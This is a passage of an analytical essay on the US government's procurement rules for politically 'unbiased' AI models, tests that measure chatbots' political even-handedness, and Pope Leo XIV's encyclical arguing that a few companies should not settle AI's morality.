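The order applies only to what the government buys, and Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, set out the details in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). This guidance covers any language model an agency procures, including one inside a larger software product. It exempts AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. It also exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there too, and free open-source models, although agencies should still check them before use.

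Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can also ask about the hidden instructions that steer the model, the content filters, any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticizes this reliance on self-evaluation and the weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

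The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, then drafted a standard clause. Its wording changed considerably during drafting.

| Document | Rule on ideology | What the vendor must do | If the vendor falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, July 2025 | No "dogmas such as DEI" | Comply, partly by disclosing its judgments | It pays the cost of removing the model if the contract ends |
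| OMB memo, December 2025 | No "dogmas"; DEI not named | Supply the documents | The agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | DEI named again | Make "commercial efforts" and let the government test the model | Suspension until it fixes the problem, and removal costs |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | No explicit ban on ideological judgments | Make "reasonable efforts" at accuracy | Suspension at any time; removal costs capped at 25% of the order |

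The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was stricter than the order. It banned intentional ideological judgments even if users could see them, and it let the government test models against benchmarks it had no duty to disclose. It also barred models from refusing requests because of their vendors' discretionary policies, which would have overridden some of the rules companies write for their chatbots.

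Contractors objected to the proposed rules. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies, argued that the draft's standards were vague and that models which produce probable answers cannot be perfectly accurate, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). GSA conceded much of this. The final clause dropped the ban on partisan judgments, but the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government", Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

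The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The next day the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials templates for applying the two principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, notes that compliance is mandatory but that each part of the department may adapt the wording to the risk. The order had become a routine part of contracting by late October 2026, but how officials will use their right to test for ideology is much less clear.

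### The case for neutral machines in public offices

Suppose a citizen asks a federal housing agency whether the government should give Black first-time buyers extra help, and a clerk has a chatbot draft the reply. If the draft presents either answer as settled, the agency lends its authority to a view that many citizens reject. Those citizens fund the model through their taxes and cannot switch to another government. Unlike a private magazine, which may campaign for its opinions, a public office has to serve people who voted the other way.

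Accuracy matters for the same reason. A pupil who asks for a picture of the men who signed the Declaration of Independence should see what they looked like. Changing their race hides who held power in 1776, so critical theorists also have reason to object.

The order's defenders can also borrow an argument from emancipatory ethics. If a few employees of a company in San Francisco write their moral views into a model, they can influence thousands of government letters without answering to anyone who receives them. This is a form of domination even if their views are correct. An elected president who sets conditions on public purchases at least answers to voters, and the order lets developers keep a judgment in a model if they disclose it.

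The charge of partisanship is serious. Gerdes wants researchers to side with the weaker party, and Mitra rejects neutrality between oppressor and oppressed. A university researcher may reasonably take sides, because others can publish a reply. But if an agency bought a search engine built on Mitra's programme, citizens who disagreed about who is oppressed would be paying for a tool designed on the assumption that they are wrong.

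### The reply that neutrality favours those in power

An emancipatory critic would answer that keeping existing power relations in place is also a choice. Suppose the housing agency's chatbot is neutral between its users and is equally good at helping a landlord write an eviction notice and helping a tenant contest one. The landlord still has an advantage, because the landlord sends notices every month and has a lawyer to check them, while the tenant may have three days and no computer. The imbalance is greater when the agency uses the model for its own work, because the agency gives the model its instructions and the tenant only receives the letter. The order regulates what a model says about contested ideas, so an agency could comply fully while using the model to refuse people help more efficiently.

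The reply is correct, but it proves less than some of its supporters want, because officials can come closer to neutrality even if perfect neutrality is impossible. Every way of running a public library affects who has power in a town, but a librarian who shelves books by both parties is less partisan than one who removes one party's books.

The five requirements of an emancipatory approach concern who has authority over a system and whether people can refuse it. They don't call for a chatbot with progressive opinions either. A government chatbot that steered tenants toward a supposedly correct view of their oppression could be accused of paternalism. A tenant facing eviction needs an accurate account of her rights and somebody who must reconsider the decision. The order gives her no vote, and it expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. OMB requires a channel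 for users to report biased answers, but a tenant who gets a letter from a clerk may never know that a model wrote it.

### Who decides what counts as ideology

Critics also say that the order itself favors certain values. The only ideology it names is one that its author's opponents are more likely to hold, and all three of its examples concern models that leaned left. Developers can learn from it exactly which progressive ideas could lose them a contract, but they have to guess which conservative ones might.

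The list of concepts also creates a conflict between the two principles. Suppose an analyst asks why Black families in an American city own fewer homes than white families. An accurate answer would mention that from the 1930s federal officials refused to insure most mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. Many scholars would call this systemic racism. A model can report the history without using the phrase, but a cautious vendor may train it to avoid the whole subject. A model that blamed the entire gap on racism would claim more than the evidence supports, because incomes, ages and local house prices also differ, and scholars disagree about how far earlier discrimination explains those differences. The truth-seeking principle is enough to rule out both avoiding the history and overstating its effect, but the list makes only the overstatement look risky to the vendor.

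The final clause omits the list, which answers part of this criticism. Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) takes its title from Jessica Tillipman's reaction to the change. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the original requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still worries about the test for "unsolicited ideological content". She wants to evaluate models for bias, but fears officials could label any content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with its maker. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter version leaves less room for political misuse, though he says an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

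### Two ways of measuring even-handedness

Officials who want to test AI for ideology need a way to measure it. In November 2025 Anthropic published a method called Paired Prompts, which uses pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite sides, such as one to argue that a higher minimum wage helps workers and one to argue that it hurts them. The test had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Anthropic admitted that there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias, according to *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (Axios, 2025).

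Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers for differences in depth, engagement and quality. It also recorded refusals and whether an answer acknowledged opposing views. The main score is the share of pairs it judged even-handed. eWeek's *Anthropic* describes the comparison of six models. Newer models have since replaced all six.

| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
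| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic's model was grading itself and its competitors, so the company had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on which company's model grades it.

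A deeper weakness is that the test measures whether a model treats both sides alike, not whether what it writes is true. A model that wrote equally fluent essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would look even-handed. The testers avoid this by choosing topics on which reasonable people disagree, but that requires them to judge which questions are open.

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a different test, in which the Washington Post asked the models political questions and classified each answer by whether it gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 70%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning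 arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47%, and never gave only right-leaning ones.

These figures look worse for the companies than they are. The test covered about 29 issues, so each issue moves a score by more than three percentage points. The Post also limited the length of the answers, and models often give only one side when they have room for just a sentence or two. They present both sides much more often without that limit, and even more often when the questions leave out positions that few voters in either party hold. But even if the true figures are much lower, it is striking that hardly any of the one-sided answers leaned right.

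Claude did far better on Anthropic's test than on the Post's, partly because the tests measure different things. A model can write equally good speeches for two politicians and still give a one-sided answer when a voter asks which one is right. A vendor could therefore truthfully report a 95% score to an agency and then fail the agency's own test.

Neither test shows whether anyone intended the bias. The order prohibits only judgments that developers "intentionally encode", so a model could lean heavily and still comply. The Post found that even Grok and Gab's Arya, which their makers position as conservative alternatives, leaned left more often than not. This suggests that much of the lean comes from training text or raters' choices rather than a decision to promote progressive views.

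### A standard that neither side writes alone

A government could reasonably require a model to help with opposing requests equally well and to describe each position in a way its supporters recognize. People on both sides would accept these requirements. Testers can check the descriptions by asking each position's supporters whether they approve. They should then multiply the two parties' approval rates, as the researchers did with clusters of voters in Anthropic's public vote, so that high approval from one party cannot make up for low approval from the other.

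Agreeing on which questions are open is harder. No formula can settle this, so people have to decide, and the least bad arrangement is probably a panel for which the two opposing parties each choose half the members. The panel could publish its list of open questions with reasons and send factual disputes to specialists. Vendors and users could appeal its decisions. Since neither party could change the list without the other, a new president would have less reason to rewrite it.

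This standard would still cover only disagreements between two political parties. Noncitizens cannot vote for either party, and neither may have a position on the letter a tenant facing eviction has received. The panel would need members from the groups most affected by an agency's model, or "both sides" would come to mean the two best-organized sides. With those members, the standard would be worth having because it could stop a public chatbot from taking sides between opinions. Someone else would still have to examine what the agency uses the chatbot for.

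### Procurement as a way of setting values

Buying is one of the easiest ways for a government to shape a model. Trump needed no new law to set the conditions, and agencies can enforce them by withholding money. The law review article *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) compares memos from the Biden and Trump administrations and calls such documents "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures for agencies. Biden's memo of March 2024 told agencies to look for algorithmic discrimination and to consult affected communities about systems that could endanger people's rights. An emancipatory critic will prefer those instructions, but they also came from the Office of Management and Budget and lasted only until the next president replaced them.

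A dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure a government can apply. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Trump called it a "radical left, woke" company and at one point ordered agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon listed it as a supply-chain risk, as 商傳媒 reports. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer considered it a threat to national security. The dispute was about military use, not DEI or the accuracy of Claude's answers, so "woke" had come to cover a company's refusal to drop its limits on that use. Anthropic's published scores for even-handedness did not protect it. Burr &amp; Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that GSA released its March draft, which includes the ban on refusals, after this break.

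It is unclear how much such pressure changes the chatbots that everyone else uses. A vendor can add instructions for government customers and leave its public product alone. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that, apart from Grok, they had not changed much in response to the new politics in Washington. However, a company that expects more of its income to come from the government may find one cautious model cheaper to maintain than two.

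The final GSA clause makes the government less accountable in one respect than the June draft would have. The draft let an agency suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with its performance problems, which implied that there had to be a problem. The final clause lets an agency suspend a model at any time. A vendor can go to court, as Anthropic did, but it is safer to guess what officials want and supply it. Officials who favoured the poor, religious minorities or trade unions could use the same power just as quietly.

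Congress could limit that power by requiring agencies to publish their tests and give written reasons for a suspension. The current limits are weak. OMB's memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it, but the order has no expiry date. The next president could revoke the order, or keep it and change what officials count as ideological.

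## The papal encyclical on who decides the morality of AI

A US president can change which values federal agencies accept in a chatbot, and a handful of companies choose the values of the chatbots that everyone else uses. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), Pope Leo XIV objects to leaving such choices to any small group, however good its intentions. Fortune (2026) describes an encyclical as one of the most authoritative teaching documents a pope can issue.

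Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended industrial workers' right to earn a fair wage and form associations. *Rerum Novarum* began the modern Catholic teaching on economics and politics known as social doctrine, and Leo XIV applies its principles to AI.

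### Subsidiarity and the technology companies

Subsidiarity is the principle that higher authorities should not take over what individuals, families and local communities can do for themselves, and should help them do it. Pius XI formulated it in 1931, in an encyclical that also criticized the concentration of economic power, but popes have mostly used it to limit the state. Leo XIV observes that large technology companies have replaced the state as the highest level in digital life. They set the conditions of access, decide what people see and shape their economic opportunities. He therefore wants independent checks on these companies, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and ways for people to seek redress. Governments have to secure all this with rules, so that schools, associations and local communities have a voice in decisions about jobs, services and data.

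Subsidiarity assigns each decision to the lowest level that can handle it, which is not always the local one. Suppose a city's schools are considering a tutoring chatbot. Teachers and parents can decide whether nine-year-olds should use it and for which subjects, so neither the education ministry nor the vendor should decide for them. One school cannot audit the model, so a public body has to. A rule against helping anyone make a biological weapon has to apply everywhere, because an exception for one school would endanger the rest.

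Leo also objects to presenting people with decisions that others have already made. Amsterdam's welfare department did this when it brought Smart Check to the Participation Council. By his standard, the department should have asked welfare recipients what was wrong with its checks before it chose a model as the remedy.

Local control is also risky, since the parents at a rich school might use it to keep the best tutoring for their own children. Leo answers that subsidiarity without solidarity ends up protecting particular interests. The principle is sound, but it does not settle when the city should overrule the parents.

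### The preferential option for the poor

Leo XIV writes that social justice begins with the least among us, and he names the poor, migrants, refugees and victims of violence. Catholics call this commitment the preferential option for the poor. The term means a decision, which the Church considers a duty, to stand with the poor and put them first without excluding anyone else.

The phrase "preferential option for the poor" comes from Latin America. In 1968 the region's bishops met in Medellín, Colombia, and blamed poverty there on unjust structures. Gustavo Gutiérrez, a Peruvian priest, developed the idea in *A Theology of Liberation* (1971), the book that gave liberation theology its name. He argued that theologians should reflect on the practice of Christians who have joined the struggles of the poor, and that salvation includes liberation from oppression in this life. He drew on Marxist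 social analysis and on the work of Marcuse and Freire, so the movement shares some sources with secular critical theory. In small "base communities", landless farm workers and slum dwellers read the Bible together and discussed what it meant for their own lives. The bishops adopted the preferential option for the poor at their next conference, in Puebla, Mexico, in 1979.

In 1984 the Vatican's doctrinal office, led by the future Benedict XVI, warned that some liberation theologians had borrowed uncritically from Marxism and made class struggle the key to the Christian faith. John Paul II nevertheless adopted the option for the poor in his own teaching, along with the idea of "structures of sin", arrangements that grow out of people's wrongdoing and make further wrongdoing easier. Leo XIV, who spent many years in Peru as a missionary and bishop, cites John Paul II for both ideas.

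Such structures can perpetuate injustice without anyone intending it. If hiring software marks down applicants who have been out of work for a long time, each rejection lengthens the gap and makes the next one more likely, even if nobody at the company dislikes the unemployed. Leo says that justice also has to repair past wrongs, including colonialism and racial or gender discrimination, and to give a voice back to people others have ignored. This goes further than the worst-off rule in the harvesting game, which took the unequal fields as given.

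### Why a more moral AI is not enough

Leo XIV denies that AI is morally neutral, because every technical tool embodies priorities in what it measures, ignores and optimizes, and in how it classifies people. A welfare office that uses a model to rank applicants adopts the model's priorities, and the ranking's apparent objectivity makes them harder to dispute. If a system treats some lives as less worthy, or excludes people without giving them a way to appeal, Leo does not think its users' good intentions are enough to justify it.

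He applies this to alignment in paragraph 107. The argument has five steps, of which the fourth is largely implicit:

1. Anyone who aligns an AI system builds a particular moral outlook into it.
2. A few companies control the most important systems, and many other people depend on them.
3. Unless the public can openly discuss that outlook and hold it to shared standards of social justice, the companies will impose it on everyone else, as "the invisible infrastructure of these systems".
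4. It is wrong for a few people to settle the morality that others must live under, even if they settle it well.
5. A more moral AI is therefore "not enough if that morality is determined by a few". Political action has to be able to slow development down and protect communities' opportunities to take part and ask questions.

Two arguments support the fourth step. The first is that the few may be mistaken and nobody else could correct them. This is a good reason for caution, but it would no longer apply if a company's moral judgment proved reliably better than the public's. The second comes from subsidiarity. Leo holds that all people are called to take ownership of their lives and help shape their society, so a company that decides for them wrongs them even if it decides well. This argument resembles the objection to the kind landlord, and it is stronger than the first because it doesn't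 depend on the company making mistakes.

Elsewhere in the letter, Leo supports giving AI systems values and sound judgment as far as possible, but he objects to treating this kind of alignment as enough.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the rules for their chatbots, so they could reply that their moral outlook is no longer invisible. This allows open discussion, which is half of what Leo asks for, but nobody outside the companies can hold the rules to a shared standard.

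The phrase "shared standards of social justice" is the hardest part of the argument to apply. Suppose a company run by devout Catholics trained its chatbot to talk every user out of having an abortion, which Leo considers gravely wrong. By his own argument this would be an imposition, because a few people would have settled the question for users of every faith and none. He could not exempt the company for having the correct outlook, because other companies think theirs is correct too. But he would not leave the standards to a vote. He warns that powerful people might deny basic rights after obtaining an apparent consensus from a frightened or manipulated population. The most defensible reading is that human rights limit what anybody may decide and public argument settles the rest. People would still disagree about which rights there are, as they do over abortion.

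David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, raised a different objection. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), he praised the pope's concern for human dignity but asked how anyone would stop governments with sweeping powers over AI from using them to censor, surveil and control citizens. He called this "the real alignment problem". The US government's right to suspend a vendor's model at any time shows that the danger is real. Sacks's objection is a better argument against unchecked government power than against Leo, who also wants independent oversight and a role for communities. But Leo still needs to explain how to keep a government from capturing the overseers.

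### Shared data, hidden workers and disarmament

Leo XIV wants to treat data as a common or shared good because many people contribute to it. He bases this on an older doctrine, the universal destination of goods, which holds that God gave the earth to everybody. Under this doctrine, private property is legitimate, but owners must use it in ways that also serve others. Leo extends the doctrine to patents, algorithms, digital platforms and data.

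Leo wants people to be able to decide who uses their data, how, and for whose benefit. This rules out treating a common good as something that anyone may take, which would let a company claim Te Hiku's recordings of elders as the heritage of humanity. He makes the point in a passage on health data from poorer regions, which outsiders often collect in the name of aid or research and can then use to decide who gets medicines and investment. He calls this a new form of colonialism. He leaves open what should happen when contributors disagree, for instance if some patients in a village want to share their records with researchers and others fear that an insurer will get them.

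Paragraph 109 derives a demand about AI from each of five principles of social doctrine. The examples in the last column are not Leo's.

| Principle | What Leo demands | With hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Common good | Expose the new monopolies and their hold over knowledge, wealth and politics | A regulator publishes how many employers rely on the same vendor |
| Universal destination of goods | Give everyone access to the technology and the education to use it | Applicants can run their own applications through the program |
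| Subsidiarity | Let communities make choices and corrections, not just monitor standards set elsewhere | A local union and employers can change the criteria |
| Solidarity | Recognize the hidden and often exploited workers behind the systems | The vendor discloses who labelled its data and what they earned |
| Justice | Question who can train models and who is merely subjected to them | Applicants have a say before anyone builds the program |

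Leo's account of hidden workers agrees with the evidence from Nairobi. He describes data labellers and content moderators, many of them young women, who do distressing work for very low pay. He also describes children who process minerals for computer hardware. He writes that technology contradicts human dignity if it "promises emancipation" but subordinates people around the world.

Leo's remedy for the concentration of power is to "disarm" AI. He applies the word beyond weapons to include ending the race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets, breaking monopolistic control, and rejecting the idea that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". The word suits the problem because a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals, much as a country that disarms alone may be at the mercy of its neighbours. That makes agreements necessary, but Leo is specific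 about them mainly for war, where he rules out letting AI make lethal decisions and calls for an international framework to curb the technological arms race.

Leo is less clear about refusal. Gerdes insists that "no" must be a possible answer to a new system, while Leo says the main choice is between building for domination and building together, rather than between yes and no to technology. He does accept that society may sometimes need to adopt AI more slowly. A community that wants no fraud model at all could appeal to subsidiarity, but what Leo says about technology supports it less directly.

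### God-given dignity as a foundation

Secular critical theorists would recognize much of this, because Leo XIV traces harm to structures, asks who holds power and distrusts claims of neutrality. He differs from them most in his view of conflict and his reasons for objecting to domination.

Since *Rerum Novarum*, popes have offered cooperation between workers and employers as an alternative to class struggle. Leo's main image is the biblical story of Nehemiah, who assigned each family in Jerusalem a section of the ruined wall to rebuild. In Leo's version, entrepreneurs and workers each have a section. Honneth would object that groups with conflicting interests, such as a hiring-software company and the applicants it screens, are not working on a shared project. Leo does support trade unions, which exist because interests conflict, but he also relies heavily on the conscience of developers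 and makes a special appeal to them.

The pope opposes domination because he believes God created every person and loves them without condition. Human dignity therefore cannot be earned or lost, whatever a person's ability, wealth or behaviour. This gives believers a reason why some power relations are wrong and not merely unequal, which critics say critical theory lacks. It also covers people who cannot demand reasons from anybody, such as newborn babies and people with severe dementia, more easily than a theory that starts from people's own objections.

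Nonbelievers can accept the conclusion in two ways. They can follow Leo's argument because it rests partly on reason, which he and his predecessor, Francis, hold can find universal values by examining human nature. They can also agree for their own reasons, in the kind of overlapping consensus that Gabriel looks for. Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who spoke when Leo presented the encyclical, grew up as a "devout evangelical Christian" and later became an atheist (Fortune, 2026). He could endorse much of the letter without its theology.

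But the religious foundation also supports conclusions that many critical theorists reject. Leo uses the same idea of dignity to argue for a right to life from conception, and he describes the family as founded on the union of a man and a woman. Many feminist and queer theorists regard these teachings as part of the domination they want to end. If a woman asks a chatbot where she can get an abortion, both she and Leo can appeal to human dignity. Forst would ask whether a restriction can be justified to her with reasons she could not reasonably reject, whereas Leo holds that abortion is wrong regardless of what she could accept. Leo's religious foundation explains why every person matters, but people who disagree about God cannot use it together to settle what follows.

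A firm foundation does not guarantee that people will apply it correctly. The Church took eighteen centuries to recognize explicitly that slavery was fully incompatible with human dignity, as Leo acknowledges, although Christians already believed that God had created every person in his image. Church institutions owned slaves, and in the early modern period popes authorized rulers to subjugate and in some cases enslave "infidels". Leo asks for pardon in the Church's name.

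### A hierarchical critic of concentrated power

The Church can be criticized on the same grounds as the technology companies it criticizes. Only cardinals, all of them men, elect the pope, and Catholics cannot vote him out. Under canon law, the Church's legal code, no one can judge him. Canon law also gives parish pastoral councils only a consultative vote, which leaves parishioners in roughly the same position as Amsterdam's Participation Council. In 1985 the Vatican silenced Leonardo Boff, a Brazilian liberation theologian, for about a year after he wrote a book criticizing the Church's use of power.

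In paragraphs 86 to 89, Leo XIV says the Church must apply social doctrine to its own structures, with transparency, accountability and genuine participatory bodies. He asks it to listen to victims of abuse, including sexual abuse and abuses of power, acknowledge the harm and make reparation. He also encourages regular assessments of how ministers exercise their responsibilities, intended for learning rather than judging individuals.

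This is a more candid self-examination than most institutions publish, but it does not change anyone's powers. A bishop who receives a poor assessment keeps his office unless the pope removes him, and the parish council still cannot overrule its priest. Leo's standard for AI companies requires more than a promise to listen from those in charge.

An argument against concentrated power can be sound even when a powerful man makes it, so the objection does not refute paragraph 107. But it does count against treating the Vatican as the authority on which standards are "shared". Leo partly accepts this when he repeats his statement that the Church does not claim a monopoly on truth. TechCentral.ie's *Pope Leo XIV* describes talks between church officials and policy directors from Meta, Google and Amazon. Such talks may do some good, but they are private, and Leo calls for open discussion.

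### Responses from companies and governments

At the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah (2026) conceded a central part of Leo's case. He said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He therefore asked for informed outside critics and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". He also said there is no mechanism for sharing the gains from AI with poor countries. Wagman (2026) adds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI leaders like himself should not be the ones to decide the technology's future. The Vatican had invited Olah to speak, and one of its officials acknowledged to the National Catholic Reporter that this was unusual.

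Other reactions ranged from warm to hostile. The theologian Thomas Massaro found Leo's judgments measured (*A.I. and the human person*, 2026). Field (2026), in *The Pope isn't AGI-pilled*, noted that the letter does not mention the superintelligent AI that many in the industry expect, though she thinks there are good reasons for leaving it out. The omission matters for Leo's argument because if AI systems came to make the important decisions themselves, asking which people control them would no longer be enough. According to the National Catholic Reporter, the technology investor Peter Thiel said the pope was acting as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for regulation.

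Politicians praised the encyclical without adopting its proposals. US Vice President JD Vance called it "very profound", though according to Zeale he had read only summaries and portions. His government has worked to deregulate AI. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, read two paragraphs aloud at a press conference. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, wrote to the heads of eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the letter to Meta, Khanna (2026) asked which of its policies fit the principles of human dignity and equality, how these affect its products and employment, and whether it agrees that AI companies have a duty to uphold them. He asked for replies by 1 September, but the companies are not obliged to answer.

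### What an encyclical can change

An encyclical has no force in civil law. Elham Tabassi, who directs the Brookings Institution's AI initiative, told the National Catholic Reporter that she did not expect this one to drive legislation, though it might influence the debate. *Pope Leo XIV's New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*, published in the supporters' newsletter Letters from Leo, credits it with more influence, noting that President Trump signed a previously shelved AI order only days after the encyclical was published. The timing alone does not show that the pope influenced that decision.

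So far, the encyclical's clearest effects have been on what people discuss. In August, Leo told Catholic legislators that algorithms are creating a new form of domination (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). By November, AI workers of various religions and none had gathered at three events to read the encyclical together (Dulle, 2026, *Tech industry workers gather to read Pope Leo’s A.I. encyclical*). An engineer who reads paragraph 107 with colleagues may raise it at work, but she will usually need her employer's agreement to act on it.

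The history of *Rerum Novarum* suggests that an encyclical's larger effects could take decades and depend on organizations. In Fortune (2026), the media scholar Nathan Schneider traces its influence through John Ryan, an American priest who argued for cooperatives and later advised on the New Deal, to Mondragon in Spain's Basque Country, the world's largest network of worker cooperatives. A priest founded Mondragon in the 1950s, more than sixty years after the encyclical. Leo XIII, who issued *Rerum Novarum*, deserves only part of the credit for these developments, because many other people and movements contributed to them.

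The Church can act on its own teaching sooner than that. Its schools, universities and hospitals around the world buy software. Leo XIV says people must be able to understand and contest decisions that algorithms influence. A Catholic hospital could refuse to buy any hiring program that gives rejected applicants no explanation and no appeal. It could also let its nurses and cleaners vote on whether to use a hiring program at all.
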